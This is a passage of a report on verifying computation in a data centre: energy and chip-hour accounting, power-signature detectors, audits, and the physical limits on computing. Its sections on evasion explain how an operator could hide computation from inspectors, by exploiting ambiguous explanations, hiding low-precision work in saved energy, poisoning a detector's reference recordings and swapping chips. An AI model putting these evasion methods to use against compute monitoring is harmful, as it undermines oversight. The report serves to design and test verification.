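The ratio in brackets allows for repeated operations. In the same month, 5.4 million active chip-hours at 1 kW come to 5,400 MWh, or 1.94 × 10^13 joules. If inspectors estimate the efficiency at 5.5 × 10^11 operations per joule, the machines performed about 1.07 × 10^25 operations. If the declared software repeats a tenth of its 9 × 10^24 operations, it accounts for 9.9 × 10^24. That leaves about 8 × 10^23 operations unexplained, which is 25 mind-years and three times the monthly threshold. An efficiency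 estimate 7.5% lower would have eliminated this remainder.

If the calculation allows for repeats, the operator can also cheat by claiming more of them than it made. The cautious choice is to set the ratio at 1, which allows none. In the example, this would more than double the remainder, even if the community had done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues consider making operators avoid repeats but note that this would slow training considerably. It would also conflict with the chip-hour method, which assumes that operators train as efficiently as they can. Ordinary use of a finished AI model involves no repeats by default, so the energy method suits it better than it suits training.

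The main difficulty is estimating efficiency. Baker and colleagues would infer it from the chip's temperature, cooling and wear, and from tests on similar chips, assuming that the operator runs the chip as fast as the power and temperature limits allow. They acknowledge that some operators have good reasons not to, such as accepting lower total output to get quicker replies. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the rate of work varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which is at least the 1% that the inspectorate is looking for. In a 2026 experiment on two V100 GPUs, estimates of training operations from power and other signals had a median error of 10.4%, rising to about 25% on workloads built to mislead.

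### Choosing a convenient explanation

The same readings can fit several accounts of what a machine was doing. Baker and colleagues call these accounts a "menu of options" and show how an operator could exploit them. In their simplified example, the power readings from two servers allow these possibilities:

| Server | If it ran job A | If it ran job B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 operations | 200 operations |
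| 2 | 200 operations | 100 operations |

The operator says that server 1 ran job A and server 2 ran job B, totaling 200 operations. In fact, server 1 ran job B and server 2 ran job A, totaling 400. The operator can show inspectors the results of 100 operations of each job and keep the other 200 operations secret.

The proposed remedy is for inspectors to reject wasteful explanations. They would reject the operator's story because swapping the jobs would have produced twice as much of both. An assignment of jobs to machines is efficient if no other assignment could have done more of one job without doing less of another, and inspectors would accept only assignments close to that. Honest operators would lose little, since they already want to use their machines well. But inspectors would have to know how fast every kind of machine runs every declared program, which would be harder in a community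 with a mixture of old and new accelerators.

Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated a different deception, which needs only one GPU. In the honest run, the GPU performed a declared task on numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply. In the cheating run, it performed the same number of declared operations on numbers that take less energy to multiply, and used the energy it saved for hidden 8-bit work. Both runs used the same total energy. The hidden work came to between 19% and 41% of the machine's capacity, although the declared work used no more than 22%. If every machine at the example site did the same, the community could hide the work of up to 4,100 accelerators, which is 41 times the threshold.

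They also derived an upper limit on how much an operator could hide this way. As a share of the machine's capacity, hidden work cannot exceed the smaller of

h × (r_max − r_min) / r_hidden + b and (1 − h) × g

The first expression is an energy limit. The declared work uses a share h of the machine's capacity, and each of its operations uses between r_min and r_max of energy. If the operator uses only r_min per operation while inspectors allow for r_max, the difference can power hidden operations that use r_hidden each. The term b adds any energy the operator can save on the machine's idle power. The second expression is a time limit, since hidden work has to fit into the time left over, and g is how much faster the hidden work runs than the declared work.

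For 16-bit declared work on the A100, r_min is 1.10 picojoules per operation and r_max is 2.19. Hidden 8-bit work uses as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation, which makes b about 0.26. The two limits on hidden work meet when declared work uses 42% of the machine, where both equal 1.16, or 116% of capacity. The hidden share can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations and 8-bit operations run twice as fast.

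The more inspectors know, the lower they can set the limit. Each row of the table adds to what they know in the row above. The last column assumes that all 10,000 accelerators behave like the A100.

| What inspectors know or assume | Largest hidden share | Accelerators' worth at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 11,600 |
| Its energy per operation, from running it again | 0.34 | 3,400 |
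| Hidden work costs at least as much as a real AI model | 0.071 | 710 |
| The machine was warm throughout | 0.059 | 590 |

Even 590 accelerators is almost six times the threshold. Rerunning the declared work helps only if inspectors also know the clock speed at which the operator ran it. Otherwise the limit stays near 1. Nobody has a working way to read the clock from outside the chip, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually do it. The third row assumes that the cheater is doing useful work. The operations that used the least energy in the tests multiplied zeros, which achieves nothing, so the researchers also measured part of a real language model processing real text. It used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros.

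These figures come from one type of GPU and its built-in energy counter. The calculation assumes a perfect meter, so any meter error would be additional. The researchers do not extend it to a whole data centre, where an operator could also choose how to divide the declared work among machines. The upper limits may be too high, because they assume that the operator can minimise the resources used by every part of the deception at once. The 41% that the researchers actually hid does not depend on that assumption.

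### Matching power signatures

The methods so far use only the total energy or the number of active hours. Power also rises and falls in patterns that depend on what the chip is doing, and Baker and colleagues' remaining method uses these patterns:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose readings match a declared workload

If 5.3 million of the 5.4 million active chip-hours match the pattern expected from the declared workload, the remaining 100,000 are equivalent to 139 accelerators running all month. Inspectors can determine the expected pattern by running the declared workload on similar hardware of their own or by calculating it from a model. An operator might defeat the method by doing the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern, but Baker and colleagues do not know how practical that would be.

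AI training has a recognisable pattern because the program processes a batch of data, adjusts the model, then starts the next batch. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces of one H200 GPU's power draw, sampled 10 million times a second, as it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training, inference (ordinary use of a model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, extend the idea to the power of a whole data centre. Their software detected training hidden inside declared inference, but only in simulated power readings.

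A detector trained on examples of forbidden work may miss kinds that were not in its training examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained software only on declared work and had it flag everything else. He placed a sensor around the supply cable of an H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training or running inference. The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored how much each one differed from the declared work.

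Kimpson disguised the forbidden training in five ways, including alternating it with inference, running both at once and capping the GPU's power. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. In a separate day of recordings, it also caught all 188 training episodes hidden by alternating with inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm over 8.8 hours of declared work.

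At a rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, 10,000 accelerators would produce about 27,000 a day. If each took ten minutes to check, the inspectorate would need more than 560 people working eight-hour days. The rate could also be much higher for busy machines. The GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours, and although that half-hour of inference produced no false alarms, it was too short to rule out a rate of six an hour, or about 1.5 million a day for the whole site. Inspectors could investigate only longer alarms, such as those lasting an hour, but the community could then run hidden minds in shorter bursts.

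The results also depend on a complete and honest recording of the declared work. The software uses one set of recordings to learn what is normal and another to set how unusual a window must be to trigger an alarm. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time that followed, which inspectors would notice quickly. When he left it out of only the first set, the alarm threshold rose so far that the software missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it would have appeared to work perfectly.

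A dishonest operator could deliberately cause this kind of silence. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of reference recordings that set the alarm level completely hid the best-disguised training run. Testing the software with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem, because the software still flagged more than 99% of it. Inspectors therefore need to watch the reference recordings being made and test the software with work that closely resembles the declared work. They should also record on several days, because in a smaller check that used recordings from a single session, the software flagged 29% of honest inference from other days. Kimpson compares the difficulty to identifying nuclear warheads by their resemblance to a template, where inspectors must first establish that the template is a real warhead.

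He tested one small AI model on one GPU. A community with hundreds of declared programs would need recordings of all of them, and nobody has tested how well the software handles that variety. The disguises also did not change in response to the detector, but a determined cheater would change theirs.

### Recording the data that goes in and out

Other proposals would collect evidence about each workload instead of estimating a total. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes devices that tap every cable carrying data into or out of a data centre. The devices calculate a hash of the data, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors keep the hashes, while the data stays with the operator. They can later ask for a particular piece of data, check it against its hash and have a secure facility determine whether the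 declared program produced it.

These taps are meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the building, not to stop the work itself. That may be enough for an agreement on AI, since a secret model is of limited use to a company that can't get it out. It protects digital minds much less, because a mind can suffer without sending anything out. The proposal also suggests tapping the cables between servers, which could record more of the computation directly, but a mind that fits on one accelerator may never use those cables.

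In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that totals alone are not enough against covert AI development. A total does not show which model ran or what it was used for. Cankaya proposes recording evidence that identifies each run of a model, along with the machine and the time, and rerunning a random sample to check it. If the community falsifies 500 records and inspectors check 1% of all records at random, the chance that they miss every false record is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. As with the register of machines, though, inspectors cannot draw a record that nobody made, so Cankaya includes accounting for resources among the system's additional defences.

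### Auditing a company's GPU-hours

An audit can also start from the operator's own logs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to slow the development of more capable models by moving computing capacity to other uses. To show that they had done so, companies would log the GPU-hours of every workload, along with its owner, GPU type and time. They would convert different GPUs to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and estimate how much capacity was idle. They might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research needs such audits, because a company could otherwise move the forbidden work to unmonitored machines.

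Dean and Larsen don't think that basic logging and auditing would withstand the pressure that a real slowdown would create. They argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. That figure is an estimate for a future system, not a trial result. For the example community, 6% is 600 accelerators, or six times the threshold. Those accelerators could supply 49 mind-years in a month.

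In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, 7% of a company's capacity is idle because machines are spare, broken or not yet in use. The same share of the community's site would be 700 accelerators. A log that lists these accelerators as idle does not prove that they are, but rack meters could provide further evidence because the accelerators would draw 70 kW if idle and 700 kW if busy. GPU-hour audits and power meters therefore complement each other, though neither can give a precise count of operations.

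### From AI training to simulated minds

How well these methods apply to a digital mind depends on what kind of program it is. If it resembles today's language models, the measurements on GPUs apply fairly directly, but its power signature may be the same as an ordinary chatbot's. If it emulates a brain, most of the evidence concerns a different kind of program.

The chip-hour method would be weakened most, because nobody has a record of the utilisation a good brain emulation should achieve. Simulations of neurons move a lot of data and do relatively little arithmetic, so even an honestly declared emulation might have very low utilisation. Suppose the community declares an emulation that uses 1,000 accelerators at 1% utilisation. A better program that reached 2% would do the same work on 500, and the community could use the other 500 for hidden minds without changing its declaration. If utilisation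 started at 50%, the same one-point gain would free only about 20 accelerators. To limit the risk, inspectors could have their own engineers try to speed up the declared program to see how much faster it can run.

The energy method would also become less certain. Frequent memory use raises the energy per operation, and some programs update a neuron only when a signal reaches it, so the computation needed for a declared mind could change with its activity. Inspectors also could not rely on assumptions about what a cheater must be running. Kimpson and colleagues' first upper limit falls from 1.16 to 0.66 if hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers. That assumption is reasonable for training a leading AI model, but nobody knows what precision a mind needs.

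Signature checks carry over better if they look for departures from declared work. When Kimpson ran undeclared programs that had nothing to do with AI, his software was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a detector trained to recognise AI training raised no alarm. An undeclared emulation would probably set off the same kind of alarm as those programs. But a second copy of a declared mind would not, because it would run the same program and could draw power in the same pattern. The community could declare a mind that lived well, then use machines it had listed as running something similar to run a copy that lived badly. Inspectors would have to count the copies that had run and examine what each experienced.

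Scher and Thiergart suggest another kind of evidence for AI training, which is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips so that no group can take part in a large training run, whatever its owner declares. The limit would not restrict minds that fit on one accelerator, but it might help if each mind needed the memory of 40 accelerators and the limit applied to smaller groups.

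Baker and colleagues briefly discuss how to handle non-AI programs in AI data centres. The operator could move them to ordinary processors or redesign them as neural networks, or inspectors could develop a verification method for each program. If the work isn't sensitive, inspectors could look at the program and its data. The example community has already agreed to open its declared workloads to inspectors, so direct inspection is easier there than at an AI company, although the minds may want some privacy.

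Rerunning a sample of a mind's declared computation may make the mind live through that period again, including any suffering in it. AI verification does not usually have to consider this problem. Inspectors could keep the samples short. Rerunning one random second from each day would repeat about 0.001% of the mind's life. The inspectorate could also agree in advance never to replay periods that the community had reported as distressing. A dishonest community could then protect its false records by reporting those periods as distressing, so inspectors would need another way to check them.

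## What the laws of physics allow a given amount of energy to compute

All the methods described so far for converting energy into operations depend on knowing the chip. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold on a single A100, and a community might own processors that no inspector has tested. A limit on operations per unit of energy that came from physics alone would hold for any hardware, and the inspectorate could multiply it by the metered energy to find the most the community could have computed. Physics does set such a limit for machines that erase information as they work, which includes nearly every computer in use. But the limit is hundreds of thousands of times higher than today's accelerators reach, and a computer that avoided erasing information could in principle exceed it.

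### The heat released by erasing a bit

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was before. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that this must release at least a certain amount of heat, now called the Landauer limit.

The argument starts from entropy, which depends on the number of states a physical system might be in. If there are W equally likely states, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. After erasure it can only be 0, and its entropy is zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Adding heat Q to surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, and therefore

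Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K, about room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At 3 K the minimum is a hundredth of that. Lloyd's more intuitive explanation, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, is that the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere.
Transferring it to another bit only moves it within the computer, while transferring it to the random motion of molecules turns it into heat.

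Physics sets a minimum energy for a computation only when it loses information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone can work out the input from the output, and the gate has no minimum energy. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. If the gate discards its inputs, it loses information. With random inputs it loses 1.19 bits on average, and must release at least 1.19 times the Landauer limit as heat.

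Real machines release far more heat than the limit requires. A modern transistor uses about 10^-16 joules per logical operation, roughly 35,000 times the limit (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025, *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*). *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of a billion times the limit. The estimates differ largely because of what counts as an operation. The example accelerator uses 350 million times the limit for each arithmetic operation, but a single multiplication involves many transistors.

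### Measuring the limit

The amount of heat is so small that nobody confirmed the limit in an experiment until about fifty years after Landauer proposed it. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes a memory made from one microscopic particle that could rest in either of two energy wells. The left well stood for 0 and the right for 1 (*A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, 2025), and a fast camera followed the particle as the researchers forced it into the chosen well. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

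*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a test on tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical computer memory than a particle in liquid is. The energy lost matched Landauer's limit to within two standard deviations.

An October 2026 experiment shows how close a faster device might come to the Landauer limit. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) used a vortex, a small whirlpool of current in a superconducting film, at 4.2 K. They pushed it back and forth between two resting places and calculated the work from changes in its magnetic field. Some of the slowest cycles took less work than the limit, but at those speeds the vortex was also hopping between the two places at random and couldn't have stored a bit, so this doesn't contradict Landauer.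 The continuous pushing also didn't truly erase a bit, so the researchers simulated an erasure. They estimate that a working bit would need about 5 times the limit at 150,000 cycles a second, and about 10 times at 250 million.

### What one kilowatt could pay for

One kilowatt at 300 K can power about 3.5 × 10^23 bit erasures a second. To convert this into operations per second, the inspectorate has to assume how many bits each operation erases. For present designs, 1,000 is a reasonable round number. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each operation, that is 480 switches, not counting control circuitry.

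One kilowatt could then power 3.5 × 10^20 operations a second. If a mind needs 10^15 operations a second, the central estimate based on the human brain, one kilowatt could run about 350,000 minds, compared with one on the example accelerator. The 100 minds that would just reach the inspectorate's threshold would together need only 0.3 watts, while a good electricity meter on the full site has an error of 50,000 watts.

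The figure of 350,000 minds per kilowatt is less certain than the Landauer limit because it also depends on how many bits each operation erases and how much computation a mind needs. It assumes 1,000 bits erased per operation. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping a 16-bit result erases at least 16 bits, so a design that erased nothing more could support about 22 million minds. The estimate of a mind's needs makes an even larger difference. With 1,000 bits erased per operation, a kilowatt could support 35 million minds if each needed 10^13 operations per second, but only 0.35 of a mind at 10^21. The physical limit would therefore be useful if minds needed very large amounts of computation, but nobody knows that they do.

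Cooling the computer doesn't raise the limit on computation if the heat ends up in a warm room. A refrigerator that takes heat from a chip at 3 K and releases it at 300 K must release at least 100 times as much as it took in. This cancels the hundredfold saving on each erasure, so the minimum total is again 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Real refrigerators use more. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, makes a similar point about the vortex memory, whose refrigerator considerably shrinks its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Computing cold saves energy only where the surroundings are also cold, as they can be for a computer that radiates its heat into space.

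### Computing without erasing

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can compute without erasing any information. Each step of a reversible computation leaves enough information to work out the previous step, so the Landauer limit sets no minimum on the energy the computation uses.

A reversible computer can be built from Toffoli gates, which have three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the first two, which are preserved. Toffoli gates can carry out any computation, but they leave intermediate results in memory, and erasing those would release the heat that the gates avoided. The computer instead copies its answer into blank memory and then runs the program backwards, which returns the memory that held the intermediate results to zeros.

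This roughly doubles the number of operations, and the computer has to store every intermediate result until it runs backwards. A mind that needs 10^15 operations per second, at 1,000 bits each, would produce 10^18 bits of intermediate results every second, or 125,000 terabytes. That is a thousand times one estimate of the brain's storage, 125 terabytes. Other methods use less memory but take more time. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody knows whether every program has a reversible version that matches it in both speed and memory, even to within a constant factor.

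Running backwards also leaves the starting data in place. For a simulated mind, this would be its state at the start of, say, one second. The computer can clear the old state without erasing it only if it can calculate the old state from the new one, which is impossible if the mind has forgotten anything in between. If the computer erases a 125-terabyte state once a second, it erases 10^15 bits a second instead of 10^18, and the minimum power for one mind falls from 2.9 milliwatts to 2.9 microwatts. One kilowatt would then be enough for 350 million minds. That number isn't a ceiling either, because a computer with more memory could erase less often.

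A long computation must use some energy to correct errors. Any real device sometimes flips a bit by mistake, and correcting the mistake means getting rid of the information about which bit was wrong. Reilly and Lloyd show that if each step goes wrong with probability ε, correction must remove about ε log(1/ε) bits per step, so the energy needed grows with the length of the computation, however rare the errors are. The amount can still be tiny. If one in 10^12 of the mind's 10^18 bit operations each second failed, the computer would have to remove about 40 million bits of disorder a second, which takes roughly 10^-13 watts at 300 K. Inspectors would need to know the error rate to calculate a ceiling on computation from this energy requirement.

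### The first reversible chips

Companies and laboratories have begun to build such hardware, but none has built anything close to a reversible accelerator. The London company Vaire tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used around 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation. Ice River combines reversible logic with adiabatic switching, in which the voltage rises and falls gradually so that some of the energy flows back to the power supply. An ordinary chip changes its voltage abruptly and turns the energy into heat.

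Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder, which would correspond to a saving of 29%, and 1.77 for a simpler array of capacitors. Both fall short of the halving of electricity use that Vaire had suggested was possible, according to a May 2025 Fortune article on early tests (Kahn, 2025). Co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company's engineers had put most of their effort into the power supply and kept the logic simple, and that they planned to concentrate on the logic in their second chip.

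Outside engineers told Science News that the result was exciting but the technology would take a long time to become mainstream. Adiabatic chips are slow, so a buyer needs more of them to do the same work. *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* describes research on reversible circuits at Sandia, an American national laboratory, where the work has so far consisted mainly of simulations and small test designs. Condon and colleagues judge that reversible systems are not yet ready for widespread use. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

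Even a 30% energy saving would make the inspectorate's accounts wrong if the inspectorate didn't know about it. If accelerators could do the work of the declared ones on 0.7 kW each, the community could run about 14,300 of them on 10 MW instead of 10,000, and the extra 4,300 would be 43 times the threshold.

### Saving energy by running slowly

Avoiding erasure removes one minimum on the energy a computation needs, but circuits can waste energy in other ways. Condon and colleagues study entropy production, the heat a circuit releases beyond the Landauer minimum for its overall task. Some of this waste arises because each gate works only with its own inputs, so it may erase a bit as if it were random when another part of the circuit still holds a copy. A computer that used both copies together could clear one of them with no minimum release of heat.

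The amount of energy a circuit wastes therefore depends on its layout. Suppose a circuit has to find out whether 1,000 random bits are all 1. It can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about ten rounds. Or it can go through them one at a time, in about 1,000 rounds. The fast layout wastes energy in proportion to the number of bits, while the waste in the slow layout stays below a fixed amount however many bits there are. In the slow layout, the running answer is almost certainly 0 after the first few bits, and erasing a bit that is almost certain to be 0 takes almost no energy. Condon and colleagues also found a circuit that can sort a list with no waste, although a standard sorting network wastes more energy than sorting itself requires.

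These results assume ideal gates that work infinitely slowly. They also suggest that inspectors could not calculate the exact minimum heat for most declared programs. Even for random inputs, no known efficient method can find the best possible gates for a given circuit, though sampling can give an estimate to within a chosen margin.

*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) calculates how speed affects energy use and accuracy in a different kind of machine, the thermodynamic computer. This machine lets heat jostle a physical system until the system's average behaviour encodes an answer, such as the inverse of a matrix, and then measures that behaviour. The minimum energy wasted in moving the system to its final state is inversely proportional to the time allowed for the move. The squared error of the answer is inversely proportional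 to the time spent measuring.

Suppose the machine splits ten seconds equally between the two stages. Moving 2.5 seconds from the first stage to the second reduces the squared error by a third but doubles the minimum waste. The waste can approach zero only if the machine takes unlimited time. The calculation covers systems in which friction dominates, but the researchers expect similar trade-offs in other hardware. They also found that running the machine most efficiently requires knowing the answer in advance, so they designed methods that come close to that efficiency without knowing the answer.

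Slower machines can do more computation with the same power, which matters for an energy account. Suppose that energy per operation falls in proportion to speed, and that a community replaces one chip with 100 of the same kind, each running at a tenth of the speed. Each chip does a tenth as many operations at a tenth of the energy per operation, so it draws a hundredth of the power. Together they draw as much power as the original chip and do ten times the work. A mind on such hardware would live more slowly, but the community could run more minds at once, and total mind-years would still rise tenfold.

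Real silicon stops following this rule below a certain speed. Transistors leak some current even when they aren't switching, and when each operation takes long enough, the leakage uses more energy than the slower speed saves. But a community with efficient reversible chips would gain computation by adding chips without increasing its power supply, so the inspectorate would need to count the chips as well as meter their power.

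### A limit on speed

Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit, the Margolus–Levitin bound, on how fast a physical system can change from one state to another that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the first. This bound applies to reversible computers too.

*Spacetime foam* (2008) includes a short proof. Let S be the overlap between the system's starting state and its state after a time t. It is 1 at the start and 0 once the two states are fully distinguishable. S is a sum of waves, one for each energy level of the system. Applying the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) to each wave gives

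Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of the overlap, E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and h is Planck's constant. When S reaches 0, both parts are 0, so the inequality requires t to be at least h/(4E). A system can therefore make at most 4E/h such successive changes per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule.

Lloyd used the bound to calculate the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. If all its mass became energy available for computing, it would have 9 × 10^16 joules and could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Splitting the energy among many processors would not change the total. He didn't suggest that anyone could build such a computer, whose memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error in 10^10 operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts,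 about the power output of the Sun. For ordinary matter that stored a bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimated 10^40 operations per second.

An inspectorate can't apply this bound using an electricity bill, because the E in the formula is the energy present in the machine and the bill records the energy that passed through it. A reversible computer can draw energy from a battery, use it to carry out an operation and return it. One joule kept in the machine for a 30-day month would allow up to 1.6 × 10^40 changes of state without any of it being consumed. That is about 10^15 times the number of operations the whole declared site could perform in the month.

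The bound may not limit operations, because a computation doesn't have to reach a fully distinguishable state at every step. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum system that passes through only a few distinguishable states however many operations it performs, so its operations per second per joule can grow without limit as the computation gets longer. Jordan concludes that a true limit would need further assumptions, such as limits on information density and signal speed. Those would apply to the machine's size, which an electricity meter does not measure.

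### How much better ordinary chips can get

The inspectorate could get a lower ceiling by assuming that the community uses ordinary silicon chips. Ho and colleagues estimated the best efficiency such chips could reach. They considered digital chips that store information as electric charge and lose nearly all the energy they use in switching, which excludes reversible designs.

They started with the energy needed to switch a transistor. A reliable switch needs more than the Landauer limit, because random thermal motion would otherwise flip it too often, so they assumed between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch, or about 10 to 350 times the limit. They assumed 30 to 3,000 switches for each operation on 4-bit numbers. They then added the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors, which depends on the wires' length and the square of the voltage. They left out leakage after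 calculating that it would be small in most cases. Finally, they repeatedly drew a random value for each quantity from its range and combined the values.

Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes roughly 16 times as much energy as multiplying four-bit numbers, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, or about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. GPU efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would become 207 times as efficient in about 21 years.

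Chips have improved since that estimate. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM announced a manufacturing process in June 2026 that is up to 70% more energy-efficient than its 2021 predecessor. IBM expects it could reach the market within five years. If accelerators improved by the full 70%, the example community could do the work that now takes 10 MW with 5.9 MW.

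Better design can also save energy without a new manufacturing process. *Introducing Frostbite* (Architect Labs, November 2026) presented a general-purpose processor, designed by the company's AI systems, with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern processor core on 25 workloads. Accelerators may have less to gain from redesign, because they already spend less of their energy on control circuitry than general-purpose processors. But an inspectorate that relied on last year's best figure for operations per joule could set its ceiling far too low.

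### Known and unknown hardware

An energy budget limits computation if inspectors know which chips are in use. They can test each model, find the operation that uses the least energy and divide the metered energy by that figure. At 0.786 picojoules per operation, the lowest figure measured on the A100, one kilowatt-hour allows at most 4.6 × 10^18 operations. This ceiling would be too low if the tests missed a more efficient operation or clock speed, which an operator might find. The chips' peak speed sets a second ceiling that does not depend on energy.

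If inspectors don't know which chips are in use, the ceiling on computation depends on what kind of hardware they are willing to rule out. The table assumes that a mind needs 10^15 operations per second.

| Hardware | Operations per joule | Minds per kilowatt | Power for 100 hidden minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example accelerator | 10^12 | 1 | 100 kW |
| Ordinary silicon at its estimated best | 2.9 × 10^14 | 290 | 340 W |
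| Any machine that erases 1,000 bits per operation, at 300 K | 3.5 × 10^17 | 350,000 | 0.3 W |
| Reversible machine | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | No fixed minimum |

Nobody can yet buy the hardware in the last three rows, so in the near future an inspectorate could reasonably base its ceiling on the best chips in production, with a margin for designs a community might have kept secret. It would have to raise the ceiling as chips improved.

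The more immediate danger is that the community has better chips than the register lists. Suppose it secretly replaces 100 declared accelerators with new ones that are ten times as fast and still draw 1 kW each. Ten of them can do the work of the original 100, which leaves 90 to run hidden minds with as much computing power as 900 of the old machines, or nine times the threshold. The electricity and heat meters would read the same as before, so the inspectorate would have to rely on its checks of the register to find the swap.

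## Closing the balance and judging the remainder

The register, the meters and the declared workloads each limit how much computing the community could have hidden. Inspectors close the balance by combining all three into one figure for unaccounted computation. They then judge whether measurement error could explain it.

Suppose inspectors confirm that all 10,000 accelerators are in the hall, and that the month's declared workloads account for the full working time of 8,000 of them. The community says the other 2,000 were idle. Counting the accelerators can't show whether that is true, so the count alone leaves the computing capacity of 2,000 accelerators unaccounted for. If a mind needs 10^15 operations per second, that capacity amounts to about 164 mind-years over 30 days.

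The power readings narrow this down. If the declaration is true, 8,000 machines drew 1 kW each and 2,000 drew 0.1 kW, so the average should be 8.2 MW. Each machine that was secretly busy adds 0.9 kW. If the meter shows 8.29 MW, the balance looks like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Accelerators present | 10,000 |
| Explained by declared workloads | 8,000 |
| Left open by the count | 2,000 |
| Expected average power | 8,200 kW |
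| Metered average power | 8,290 kW |
| Excess | 90 kW |
| Busy accelerators that would explain it (90 / 0.9) | 100 |
| Unaccounted computation over 30 days | 2.6 × 10^23 operations |
| The same in mind-years | 8.2 |

This figure covers only the declared machines. If the opening inventory left 200 accelerators untraced, inspectors should report them on a separate line, because those machines would be running somewhere the hall's meters do not measure.

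The calculation also assumes that hidden work runs on machines reported as idle and adds to total energy use, so it would miss hidden work that runs on energy saved from the declared work.

### How large an error to expect

To judge an excess of 90 kW, inspectors need to know how far the figures would normally differ. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which describes how widely repeated measurements scatter around their average. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 68% of readings fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

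A difference between two uncertain figures inherits the errors of both. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the excess is

σ = √(σ_metered² + σ_expected²)

The IAEA combines the errors in its four terms for material unaccounted for (MUF) by the same method. For the plutonium fuel plant that was missing 1.2 kg, the standard deviation of the MUF was about 1 kg. A plant from which nothing had been diverted would show a shortfall of 1.2 kg or more in about one year out of nine.

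Suppose first that inspectors know the community's expected power exactly and that the meter has a standard deviation of 0.5%, or 41 kW at 8.2 MW. The 90 kW excess is then 2.2 standard deviations.

### False alarms and missed detections

Inspectors need to decide in advance how large an excess will trigger an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer missed detections of undeclared computation but more false alarms.

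Suppose they accept a 5% chance of each. In a normal distribution, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If nothing is hidden, the average excess is zero, so an alarm level of 1.645σ gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the community is using hidden power L, the measured excess scatters around L instead, and 5% of results fall more than 1.645σ below it. To keep missed detections to 5%, that lower point must be no lower than the alarm level:

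L − 1.645σ = 1.645σ, so L = 3.29σ

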